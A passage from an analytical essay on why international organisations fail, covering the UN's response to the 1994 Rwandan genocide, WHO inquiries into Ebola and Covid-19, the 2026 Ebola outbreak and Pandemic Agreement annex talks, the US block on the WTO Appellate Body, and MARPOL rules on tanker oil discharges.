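In *Eyewitness to a Genocide*, Barnett (2002) attributes the UN's inaction to its culture. He draws on archives, interviews and his own experience to argue that officials stayed out because they believed it was right, not because they were incompetent or cynical. When he introduced a talk by Power on *A Problem from Hell* (2002), her history of American responses to genocide, he recalled that in April 1994 he was probably writing talking points in favour of withdrawal. His experience helps show how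 decent people reached that view, but he held it as a member of the American mission, so it is evidence about American officials at least as much as about the UN's staff.

The other main account is the report of the United Nations' independent inquiry, published in December 1999. Kofi Annan, who had run the UN's peacekeeping department in 1994 and was now Secretary-General, appointed three outsiders led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, and gave them unrestricted access to UN files. The dated cables show what officials knew on a particular day and whom they told. They reveal less about motives, partly because officials also settled matters by telephone and left little record of those calls.

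#### The size of the force

Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the planning mission to Rwanda in August 1993 and later commanded the peacekeeping force, UNAMIR, estimated that the force would need 4,500 troops. According to the United Nations inquiry, the secretariat did not expect the Security Council to approve so many. The United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and France thought 1,000 would be enough. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, therefore asked for 2,548.

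The staff withheld an option here because they expected the Council to refuse it, and the inquiry judged that this expectation was probably correct. Malis and colleagues model the same kind of anticipation in lending. The great powers did not have to veto the larger force because no one formally proposed it.

The staff also made a mistake of their own. A UN human rights investigator visited Rwanda in April 1993 and raised the possibility of genocide in a report published that August. Dallaire's planning team apparently did not know about the report, and he told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered his troop numbers if he had seen it.

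On 5 October the Council created UNAMIR with a narrower mandate than Boutros-Ghali had proposed. The Council dropped a provision for helping to recover weapons, and American amendments weakened the text further. UNAMIR was to contribute to security in the capital, Kigali, within a weapons-free area "established by the parties", a phrase that became important three months later.

#### The January cable

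On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant, a senior trainer in the Interahamwe militia. The man said the militia had trained 1,700 men and placed them around Kigali. He had orders to register all the Tutsi in the city and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. The militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops, the best equipped in the force. He offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons in return for protection for his family.

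Dallaire told headquarters he intended to act within 36 hours but admitted the offer might be a trap. Annan's deputy, Iqbal Riza, signed the replies in Annan's name. They forbade the raid because it exceeded the mandate, and told Dallaire to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and inform the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. The main concern was to avoid "the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back. The president of his party reportedly sped up the distribution of weapons in response.

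The United Nations inquiry criticises Annan and Riza for neither keeping up the pressure on Habyarimana nor telling the Council about the warning. They could at least have done so in early February, when the UN's envoy in Kigali, Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, asked for permission to seize weapons and reported that the president had done nothing. The inquiry does not criticise them for refusing the raid, since the Council had deliberately weakened that part of the mandate. It found no evidence that anyone asked the Council to correct the mandate.

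The Council's members had made the mandate weak, but the secretariat kept silent about the consequences. Even if the staff expected the Council to refuse a stronger mandate, that does not explain why they failed to give its members the information. Sharing the information would have required no troops. The members might still have refused to act, but they would have known about the alleged plan.

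Other decisions also suggest failures in the secretariat. In November 1993 Dallaire sent headquarters draft rules that allowed his troops to use force against crimes such as ethnic killings. He never received a formal answer, and the UN's military adviser later said that headquarters had no procedure for approving such drafts. In January and March 1994, Boutros-Ghali tried to hurry the peace process by threatening to withdraw UNAMIR, although Dallaire's informant had said that extremists wanted the Belgians gone. Such a threat makes sense in ordinary peacekeeping, where both sides want the mission to stay, but in Rwanda it may have encouraged those trying to wreck the agreement. The threat is the clearest fit with Barnett and Finnemore's theory, because officials applied a familiar method despite information that it could backfire.

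On 2 March Dallaire himself discounted suggestions that recent killings in Kigali were ethnically motivated, so it is too simple to say that the field commander saw the danger clearly and headquarters ignored him.

#### The April cut

On 6 April attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane, and soldiers and militia began setting up roadblocks and killing Tutsi and opposition politicians. The next day Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. The United Nations inquiry judged that UNAMIR's roughly 2,500 troops should have been enough to stop or at least limit the massacres. But the force was in no condition to do so, because only five of its armoured vehicles were roadworthy, most units had only enough drinking water for a day or two, and some contingents stopped following Dallaire's orders.

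By 9 April Annan's department was raising the possibility of withdrawal. Belgium decided to withdraw its troops and lobbied Council members to end the whole mission. Belgium is not usually called a great power, but it counts as one here because UNAMIR could not easily function without its soldiers. On 11 April the Belgian contingent left a school where about 2,000 people had sought its protection, and the soldiers and militia waiting there massacred many of them. Dallaire and his deputy said that UNAMIR headquarters had not given the order to leave.

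On 12 April Boutros-Ghali told the Belgian foreign minister that he had asked the Council for more troops. Yet neither of the two options that Riza presented to the Council on 14 April included more troops. One was to keep the force for three weeks without the Belgians, provided there was a ceasefire, and the other was to cut it immediately. On 18 April the staff proposed telling the Council to consider complete withdrawal. They did not add reinforcement as an option until the evening of 19 April. An analysis held by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum finds no record that the secretariat ever clearly passed on Dallaire's own requests for reinforcements.

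However, the Council had already heard the idea of strengthening the force from Nigeria, which circulated a draft resolution on 13 April on behalf of the Council's non-aligned members. The United States at first said it would accept only withdrawal, while Britain and Russia preferred to keep a small presence. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to reduce UNAMIR to about 270. Nigeria voted in favour because it saw no political will for anything stronger.

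The secretariat's omissions probably mattered more to the smaller members than to Washington. Several Council members later criticised the analysis they had received, and some non-permanent members learned about the genocide from private organisations. The United States had its own information. According to Power, American diplomats in Kigali had reported early on that the civil war had resumed and that civilians were being killed for being Tutsi. Senior officials remembered American losses in Somalia the year before, and feared that American troops would have to rescue other countries' peacekeepers if they got into trouble. The American government held no cabinet-level meeting on Rwanda during the genocide. A better briefing from the UN could have embarrassed it but probably would not have changed its vote.

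Later events strengthen this conclusion. On 29 April Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider and to contemplate forceful action. The Council took until 17 May to authorise 5,500 troops, and American amendments delayed their deployment. By 25 July, after the genocide had ended, UNAMIR had only 550 troops. The secretariat had changed its advice and was asking governments for soldiers, but most governments still would not send them.

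#### Caution or conviction

In Barnett's explanation, officials who have absorbed a culture of neutrality may not want a stronger force at all. This differs from wanting one but seeing no point in asking because they expect a refusal. The request for 2,548 troops looks like anticipation of a refusal, but the treatment of the genocide as a breakdown in a ceasefire looks more like the effect of culture. For weeks, both Booh Booh and Dallaire concentrated on getting the army and the rebels to stop fighting, although a truce between them would not necessarily have stopped the murder of civilians. The mission did not produce a plan that put stopping the killings first until 6 May.

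The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing* criticises the inquiry for never explaining why the UN failed to recognise the genocide. Barnett's answer is that UN staff saw a civil war because that fitted their procedures. But American diplomats, who worked under different rules, also focused on a ceasefire. Power describes State Department officials who kept warnings and moral objections to themselves because they knew what their superiors wanted to hear. Bureaucratic culture may therefore have helped shape the great power's position as well as the secretariat's, and the UN's files alone would not show this.

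On this evidence, the secretariat bears much of the blame for January to March, and the Council's powerful members and the governments that would not send troops bear most of the blame for April to July. The earlier failures are clearer examples of bureaucratic pathology, but their effect on the outcome is less certain. Even the inquiry thought the weapons in the informant's cache were too few to decide the course of the genocide.

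### Officials who look after themselves

Barnett describes officials who do harm while trying to do right. The public-choice account, which the economist Roland Vaubel applied to international organisations, holds that officials want bigger budgets and more influence, much as William Niskanen had assumed of American agencies in 1971. Member states have little reason to stop them. If an investigation would save an agency $10 million, a state that pays 2 percent of the dues would get back only $200,000, even if it did all the investigating.

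Researchers who tested Niskanen's assumption on American agencies supported it in some cases and modified or rejected it in others. Barnett and Finnemore consider it a poor guide to international staff. They note that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed expanding their own organisations.

Rwanda also counts against the simple version. A secretariat that wanted to grow would have asked for all 4,500 troops, but it requested little more than half of them and was considering withdrawal within three days of the first killings. Vaubel's defenders could reply that officials were protecting their reputation, since the peacekeeping department was already struggling to manage about 70,000 troops, members owed more than $1 billion for peacekeeping, and another failure after Somalia could have lost it future missions. That is plausible, but if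 self-interest can lead officials either to expand or to retreat, the theory needs to specify in advance which they will do.

Files and interviews do little to show which of the two accounts of motive is right. An official who wanted to save the UN from another disaster and one who wanted to save his career would have sent the same cautious cable, and few people tell an interviewer that they were thinking of their careers. Lall draws from both accounts the prediction that freer agencies perform worse. Rwanda fits this prediction poorly, because the staff deferred too readily to what they thought the member states wanted. Lall's own statistical comparison of agencies also challenges it.

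## Official inquiries into the World Health Organization

The WHO's record comes closer to allowing a check on an inquiry's diagnosis than the UN's record after Rwanda, where nobody could watch the UN face the same crisis again under better rules. Outside panels investigated the WHO's handling of Ebola in West Africa in 2014 and of Covid-19 in 2020. The WHO's member states then rewrote some of the rules the panels had criticised, and the WHO used the new rules in another Ebola epidemic in May 2026.

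### How the WHO raises the alarm

Both panels judged the WHO against the International Health Regulations, which bind all its members. The current version dates from 2005, after the SARS epidemic. A government that detects an unusual outbreak must assess it within 48 hours. If the outbreak could become an international emergency, the government must report it to the WHO within another 24 hours. This applies to any event that meets at least two of four criteria: a serious effect on public health, an unusual or unexpected character, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The WHO's Director-General then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which was the only level of alarm available in 2014 and 2020. Before deciding, the Director-General consults a committee of experts, which also hears the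 affected government.

The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Covid inquiry, describes these rules as a conservative instrument that slows action. The WHO can send experts into a country only with the government's permission. It had no explicit authority to immediately publish information about an outbreak without the government's approval, and a declaration did not oblige any state to act. The 2005 revision also added conditions the Director-General must meet before acting. Members thus seem to have taken back some of the freedom that, according to Cortell and Peterson, the medical staff had gained during SARS.

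### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

The first patient fell ill in December 2013, but the authorities did not declare an outbreak until March 2014, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). In April the WHO drew attention to an "unprecedented outbreak" at a press conference, but no international mobilisation followed. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and experienced WHO staff, some just back from the field, warned that the outbreak was serious. The Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August. In September the UN created a separate Ebola mission, which took two months to set up at the height of the epidemic. By the following May more than 11,000 people had died.

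In January 2015 the WHO's Executive Board, a governing body of member states, asked for an inquiry into the organization's Ebola response. The Director-General appointed six outsiders, led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) had unrestricted access to internal documents, interviewed senior staff and visited the three worst-affected countries, but could not fully explain the delay. Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015) quotes the panel's first report, from May, as saying it was "still unclear" why the warnings of May to July 2014 had not led to an adequate response. By July the panel had concluded that either the warnings did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not grasp their significance. The first problem would call for better reporting lines and the second for better judgement.

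The panel said more about why the WHO was slow in general. WHO staff were used to writing technical guidance, not to running large emergencies or challenging governments, and the organization's culture discouraged open criticism of senior leaders. Those leaders seem to have hoped that good diplomacy would contain the crisis. They worried about economic harm to the affected countries and remembered the criticism the WHO received for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009.

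The WHO was also short of money. After budget cuts between 2011 and 2013, its regional office for Africa had fewer than ten people working on outbreaks and emergencies across the region. The WHO had no core funds for emergency response, and its members had frozen their dues for years. Staff in country offices told the panel that emergency money arrived slowly or not at all.

The panel also criticised the members' conduct. By November 2014 only 64 countries had reported having the basic capacities that the Regulations require for detecting and responding to outbreaks. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not stated their position. Some national authorities at first denied that they had cases or understated the number. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that went beyond the WHO's advice. The restrictions kept out health workers and supplies, and gave governments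 a reason to hide the next outbreak.

Some of these findings explain the late declaration better than others. The panel measured the travel restrictions against recommendations that the Director-General issued with the declaration, so the restrictions could have delayed it only if governments feared them in advance. Lack of money probably made the WHO slower to understand the outbreak, but a declaration costs little. The Director-General already had the authority to make one, so the WHO didn't need a different charter. The panel thought a declaration called for "independent and courageous decision-making" and found none in the early months. The delay was therefore mainly the fault of the WHO's leadership, though governments that hid cases share some of the blame.

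None of those governments was a great power in the ordinary sense. But a poor country where an epidemic starts briefly controls information that the WHO needs, much as Belgium controlled troops that the UN needed in Rwanda.

### Covid-19, 2020

In May 2020 the WHO's members ordered an independent review of the pandemic. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, chose Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, to lead it, as PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reported. Their panel reconstructed events almost day by day, so readers can separate what China held back from what the WHO could not do and what it chose not to do.

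The WHO learned of the Covid-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019 in three ways. Taiwan's disease control centre emailed to ask about media reports, a system that scans public sources picked up a translated news story, and the WHO's office in China noticed a bulletin from Wuhan's health commission. None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government. The WHO asked China for information the next day and alerted all governments on 5 January. The Independent Panel called this early work "rapid and assiduous", and it was much faster than the WHO's response to Ebola in 2014.

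China was slower to share what its scientists knew. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by 2 January, but the first public sequence appeared on 11 January. Doctors in Wuhan had also seen a sign that people were infecting each other. In late December they treated a woman who had visited the market linked to many early cases, and then found similar lung scans in her husband and son, who had not been there. Chinese experts did not publicly confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January. The first WHO team reached Wuhan the same day, nearly three weeks after the WHO first asked for information.

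The panel gives these dates but does not accuse anyone of concealment. It writes of "delay, hesitation, and denial" without saying who delayed or denied. The chronology records when information became public but doesn't explain why it took so long, so it doesn't show whether officials were hiding the facts, checking them or waiting for permission.

The WHO could not have sent a team to Wuhan earlier without China's consent. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response recommended giving the WHO short-notice access to outbreak sites, standing visas for its experts, and the authority to publish information about outbreaks immediately. The authority to publish would probably make more difference, because the WHO could use it alone, while access would still depend on a government's cooperation.

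The WHO also had choices that did not depend on China. In January it told countries that human-to-human transmission was possible. The panel thought the WHO could have told them to assume it was happening, since that is a sensible assumption about any new respiratory virus. The WHO's caution followed the Regulations' approach of advising on the balance of the evidence, but the panel identified no rule that would have prevented a stronger warning.

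The WHO's other choice was when to declare an emergency. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend it. Tedros then travelled to China. The committee met again and recommended a declaration, and he declared an emergency on 30 January. The panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the WHO lost about eight days. By 30 January there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

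Most governments then lost far more time. The committee had said it was still possible to interrupt the spread of the virus, but only a minority of countries took comprehensive measures, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Many waited until the WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, almost six weeks after the declaration, though the word had no legal meaning under the Regulations. By then there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The O'Neill Institute's *Analysing the COVID-19*, a legal commentary on the report, adds that the states that did act did so in isolation. The WHO's eight-day delay probably did no more damage than the governments' much longer one, though the two are not directly comparable because early days matter more in a growing epidemic.

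The panel said little about where the virus came from and expected that scientists might need years to agree. Later investigations met more direct resistance. In March 2021 Tedros said that the WHO's international team had struggled to get raw data in China. In June 2025 the scientists advising the WHO on the origins of new pathogens reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. This is obstruction by a great power, and the WHO has no means of overcoming it. It is weaker evidence of obstruction in January 2020, since a government may share data during an outbreak and become secretive once others ask who was to blame.

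### Sorting the findings

The panels did not use the four explanations set out at the start, but most of what they found fits under one of them.

| Cause | Ebola, 2014 | Covid-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Only one level of alarm; no penalty for breaking the Regulations; countries assess their own preparedness | No right to enter a country or explicit right to publish at once; a declaration creates no duties |
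| Bureaucracy | Leaders missed or never received warnings; staff were reluctant to challenge governments | No advice to assume human-to-human transmission; emergency declared about eight days late |
| Money | Frozen dues; no core emergency funds; fewer than ten emergency staff in the Africa office | Precarious finances that threaten the WHO's independence; too little spent on preparedness |
| Obstruction | Some governments denied cases; more than 40 imposed unauthorised restrictions | Genome public nine days after sequencing; data on origins withheld |

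Governments' failure to act in February 2020 does not fit anywhere in the table. They received the WHO's warning and neglected their own job, but they did not stop the WHO from doing its job, which was to warn them. Counting their inaction as a WHO failure would make the agency look worse than it was.

Some of the other classifications are debatable. The WHO's lack of a right to enter countries is a weakness in its mandate, but the Independent Panel says members have been reluctant to grant that right, so it may also be a case of early obstruction. Members may have frozen their dues out of neglect or to keep the WHO weak. The Ebola panel reported that many members resisted an increase in 2015, but it did not report why.

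The finding on preparedness is also weaker than it looks. The Independent Panel compared several measures of preparedness with how countries fared against Covid-19, and none of the rankings predicted the results. The United States had the highest overall score on one of them, the Global Health Security Index. Political leadership and public trust, which these measures largely missed, seem to have mattered a great deal. Preparation may still help, but the scores don't show that better-prepared countries fared better.

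### Do panels spare the people who appoint them?

Members ordered both inquiries, and in each case the Director-General, whose own decisions were under review, chose who would lead the panel. Such a panel might naturally concentrate on faults that members can fix without blaming themselves, such as a gap in the rules or a cautious office culture.

Some of the evidence fits this suspicion. The Ebola panel did not blame any individual at the WHO, as the Los Angeles Times' *Report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* noted, although only one person had the power to declare an emergency. It also did not name any of the 40 or more countries whose restrictions had broken the Regulations. The Covid panel wrote that it intended "not to assign blame".

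Yet both panels harshly criticized the member states as a group. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel called their disregard for the Regulations "untenable". It asked for a study of possible sanctions and for a way to take a state that blocks health workers from reaching an epidemic to the UN Security Council. It also urged members to raise their dues by 5 percent, which they had declined to do two months earlier. The Covid panel said the Executive Board had failed to perform as an executive body. It also asked for the WHO to have the power to enter countries and publish information, which many governments would not welcome.

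The Independent Panel counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 influenza pandemic, which produced 16 reports, and found that most of their recommendations were never carried out. If the panels had recommended only easy changes, members would presumably have made most of them. Members did create a new emergencies programme inside the WHO in 2016, which required little change in their own behaviour. A separate UN panel on Ebola proposed a high-level council on health crises under the General Assembly. A UN task force reduced this to a time-limited reporting mechanism, and the eventual result, in 2018, was a monitoring board appointed by the heads of the WHO and the World Bank. Governments thus seem to avoid blame more by choosing which recommendations to follow than by influencing what panels write.

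The reports are also weak evidence about obstruction by great powers, because they usually attribute failures to "Member States" rather than to particular governments. A finding about nearly 200 governments together can't show whether the United States or China stopped the WHO from doing something, and a report that accuses neither is weak evidence that neither did.

A panel can be blunt even when the agency's head appointed it. Kofi Annan appointed the Rwanda inquiry, which reported five years after the genocide, criticised him by name and recorded what individual governments had said and done. The WHO's panels may have been more tactful because they reported during the epidemics they were studying, when the WHO still needed help from the governments concerned.

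### The amended Regulations

The Ebola panel recommended an intermediate level of alarm, so that the WHO could alert the world before an outbreak became a full emergency. In its reply, WHO (2015) passed the idea to a review committee where members could discuss it. When members amended the Regulations in May 2024, they added a level called "pandemic emergency" above the existing one. This responds to the confusion of February 2020, when governments ignored the WHO's emergency declaration and waited for the word "pandemic", but it doesn't help the WHO raise the alarm earlier.

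The Independent Panel's *It’s time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) still considers the amendments significant, because they improved the detection of threats and access to money and medical supplies. The amendments did not give the WHO the right to enter a country uninvited. The United States, which was already leaving the WHO, rejected them in July 2025.

The reformed system was tested by a new Ebola outbreak, which the authorities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared on 15 May 2026. Two days later, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced an international emergency, a step that had taken almost five months in 2014. Tedros had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, but he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the expert committee (WHO, 2026).

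The new rules may have contributed little to the fast declaration in 2026. In 2014 the WHO had difficult negotiations with the affected governments, and there is no sign of a similar dispute in 2026. The WHO's leaders also knew how harshly critics had judged the earlier delay. Either the lack of a dispute or the memory of that criticism could have led to a fast declaration under the old rules.

The epidemic grew anyway, and by 17 November WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The West African epidemic, by comparison, took about eight months to reach 1,000 deaths. ABC News reports that the Congolese outbreak had begun in February, three months before anyone declared it. Health workers mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and the first tests were for a more common type of Ebola. The type that was spreading had no approved vaccine or treatment. Armed groups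 threatened health teams in the area, and some unpaid health workers went on strike.

The comparison suggests that the much-criticized delay in 2014 accounted for only part of that disaster. A fast declaration does little about the months before anyone notices an outbreak, or about a shortage of people and medicines afterwards. But the cases differ too much to show that a fast declaration is useless, and a slow one might have made things worse.

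### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2021 the Covid panel asked members to adopt a new pandemic convention within six months. According to WHO, they adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement four years later, on 20 May 2025. But no country can ratify it until members finish an annex on how to share dangerous pathogens and the products made from them.

*As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African countries and an alliance called the Group for Equity want binding contracts, while the European Union prefers a mixed system that includes open databases. Under the African proposal, countries or regional centres would keep control of samples and genetic data, and a drug company would get access only after signing a contract with the WHO to share the benefits. These countries remember that during Covid-19 poorer states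 shared samples quickly and received vaccines last. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained that an "ideologically driven" annex was holding the whole agreement hostage.

The Agreement would have manufacturers donate at least 10 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during an emergency, and reserve another 10 percent for the WHO at cost. Neither commitment can take effect without the annex.

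WHO members missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement annex. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'* reports that all of them supported more time. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, nevertheless found delegates who thought positions were converging and saw no reason to rush.

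*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the arguments had changed little when talks resumed in November. Some negotiators maintained that companies can get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence elsewhere does not guarantee timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share more readily if they can see what they get in return. The session ended without a finished text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

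The countries with the pathogens and the countries with most of the companies are each withholding something the other side needs, so the deadlock is not simply obstruction by rich countries. In Koremenos and colleagues' terms, it is a distribution problem. The need for consensus lets either side hold out. Majority voting would formally end the deadlock, but the losing governments could still refuse to ratify the Agreement, and without the countries where the manufacturers are based, there would be few vaccines to share.

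## Comparisons that hold the rules or the powers constant

Too much differed between the WHO's Ebola emergencies of 2014 and 2026 for a comparison to isolate any one cause. A better comparison would keep the rules the same while a powerful state changed its behaviour, or keep the states the same while the rules differed, ideally with the same problem in both cases. In *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell admires three large comparative studies of environmental regimes, but points out that none of them deliberately held the problem constant. Real cases never match perfectly, so we also need to ask what else differed in each pair.

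### The WTO's Appellate Body

From 1995 the WTO had what was in effect a court of appeal for trade. When one government complained about another's tariffs or subsidies, a panel chosen for the case decided whether the measure broke WTO agreements. Either side could appeal to the Appellate Body. Its seven members served four-year terms, and three of them heard each appeal. If the losing government did not change its policy, the WTO could authorise the winner to retaliate with tariffs.

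The full membership, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, formally adopts rulings and appoints the members of the Appellate Body. It adopts rulings by negative consensus, which means that a ruling takes effect unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The founders chose this rule because under the earlier trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the losing government could block the ruling against it. But they left appointments to the Appellate Body under ordinary consensus, so any government can block one by formally objecting.

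Both rules applied on 24 November 2026. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Brazil asked for a panel to examine US duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on its goods. The United States objected, which is enough to block a first request. If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the panel will go ahead unless every member opposes it. At the same meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, that the WTO start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States objected to that too, and it can keep objecting indefinitely.

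RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* dates the American block to 2017. Members' terms then expired, so the United States did not have to dismiss anyone. Four members were left at the start of 2018, three by that October, and one on 11 December 2019, two short of the number needed to hear an appeal. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes that the Biden administration kept the block and wanted to reconsider appeals as part of a broader reform.

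A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body without members never ends. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) explains that members consider a panel report under negative consensus unless one of the parties appeals first. A government that loses can therefore shelve the ruling by appealing, as India and Indonesia have done. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that the United States did the same in February 2026 with a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. On the same day, it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time. By keeping the seats empty, this one member has restored the veto that losing governments had until the founders removed it in 1995.

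#### The American complaints

The United States says the Appellate Body broke the rules first. Its procedural complaints are that the Appellate Body often took longer than the 90 days allowed for an appeal, let members finish cases after their terms had expired, re-examined facts that were the panel's business, gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer, and treated its earlier rulings as precedents. The more serious complaint is that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never accepted, especially in cases about subsidies and about duties on goods sold abroad below their normal price. RFD News mentions Brazil's successful challenge to American cotton subsidies as one grievance. The WTO reports that in November 2026 the United States said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

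In principal-agent terms, this is a complaint about slippage. The WTO's rules also made slippage hard to correct. Members can overrule an interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but in practice they decide by consensus, so any government that had gained from a ruling could protect it. A member that objected to the trend had few tools, the most powerful being its veto over appointments.

The American complaint about deadlines was correct, and other governments shared some of its other complaints. They also tried to meet the American objections. In late 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that would have reaffirmed the 90-day limit, restricted work after a term had expired and stated that rulings do not create binding precedent. The United States did not accept it, arguing that new wording would not help unless members first understood why the Appellate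 Body had ignored the old wording. This concern about trust is reasonable, but it leaves the other members with no rule they could offer to end the block.

#### Working around the block

In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil, Canada and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It uses an existing WTO rule that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration if both agree. Participants agree in advance to use arbitration instead of an appeal, with arbitrators drawn from a standing pool of ten. Because joining is voluntary, the arrangement doesn't need a consensus of the whole WTO. Its first award, in December 2022, settled a case between the European Union and Colombia about frozen fries.

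The arrangement shows that other members can run an appeal system without the United States. They cannot use it against members that have not joined, including the United States. If Brazil wins its case over the American duties, the United States can still appeal to the empty Appellate Body.

Members have been discussing general reform since 2022, looking for ways "to patch up the WTO" (Trade β Blog, *TIMELINE*, 2026). After the American block in June 2026, Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reported fears that the United States would be equally unyielding about the reform. By November members were still holding information sessions, including one on whether to make panel rulings final. Losing parties could then no longer shelve rulings, and members would not need to agree on judges, but nobody could correct a panel's mistakes. Colombia's group argues that the rules oblige members to fill vacancies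 as they arise, regardless of the reform talks. The United States rejects the idea that the Appellate Body should operate fully while those talks continue.

#### Same charter, different behaviour

The rules on appointments did not change between 1995 and 2019, and the Appellate Body worked for as long as the United States allowed appointments. It would have kept running if the United States had continued to allow them, or if the charter had let members fill the seats by majority vote. Judged by these two counterfactuals, design and obstruction share the blame.

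It is less certain that the United States would have obeyed an Appellate Body preserved by majority vote. Without the veto, it could still have ignored rulings and accepted retaliation, or left the WTO. Either would have hurt it more than objecting once a month. For two decades, the United States lost many cases and mostly changed the offending measure or accepted the consequences, which suggests that a better appointment rule would have protected at least part of the system.

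The comparison over time is imperfect because the Appellate Body itself changed. The text of the agreements stayed the same, but two decades of rulings altered what they meant, and an American official could fairly say that it was the court that had changed. American interests changed as well. China joined the WTO in 2001 and became a much larger competitor, and the United States came to see the limits on its protective duties as more damaging. Negotiations on new trade rules stalled in the same years, so more hard questions went to the judges. The block may also have begun as a narrower dispute. In 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint one member because it disliked rulings that member had joined.

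### Two rules for the same tankers

The best evidence that design matters comes from the regulation of oil tankers. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its tanks with seawater for stability and wash out the others. Oil clinging to the tanks mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the clinging oil at about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, about twice what they spilled in accidents.

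To tackle the problem, governments negotiated a treaty known as MARPOL in the 1970s at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The treaty contains two kinds of rule. The first limits what a captain may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, the discharge must leave no visible oil on the water. Farther out, it may not exceed 60 litres per mile or a voyage total of 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. A tanker that can carry 100,000 tons may therefore release less than 7 of the 400 tons of oil that cling to its tanks.

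The other kind of rule requires owners to install certain equipment. Segregated ballast tanks carry only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 need one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 need segregated tanks, and newer ones need both.

The shipping industry supported the discharge limits but considered the equipment a waste of money. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Careful operation could provide the same protection and save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage that would otherwise go overboard, although much of that saving went to the cargo's owner, who often did not own the ship. Based on cost alone, one would expect captains to obey the limits and owners to evade the equipment rules.

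The opposite happened. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules. By the early 1990s, well over 90 percent of tankers carried the equipment that the treaty required for their age. Compliance with the discharge limits is harder to measure, because a captain who breaks them at night leaves no record, but the available evidence suggests that enforcement was weak. Duruigbo (2001), in *Multinational Corporations and Compliance with International Regulations Relating to the Petroleum Industry*, cites a 1989 study of 300 suspected violations that countries around the North Sea had referred to the ships' states of registration. Those states had acted on only 17 percent.

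#### Why owners obeyed the costlier rule

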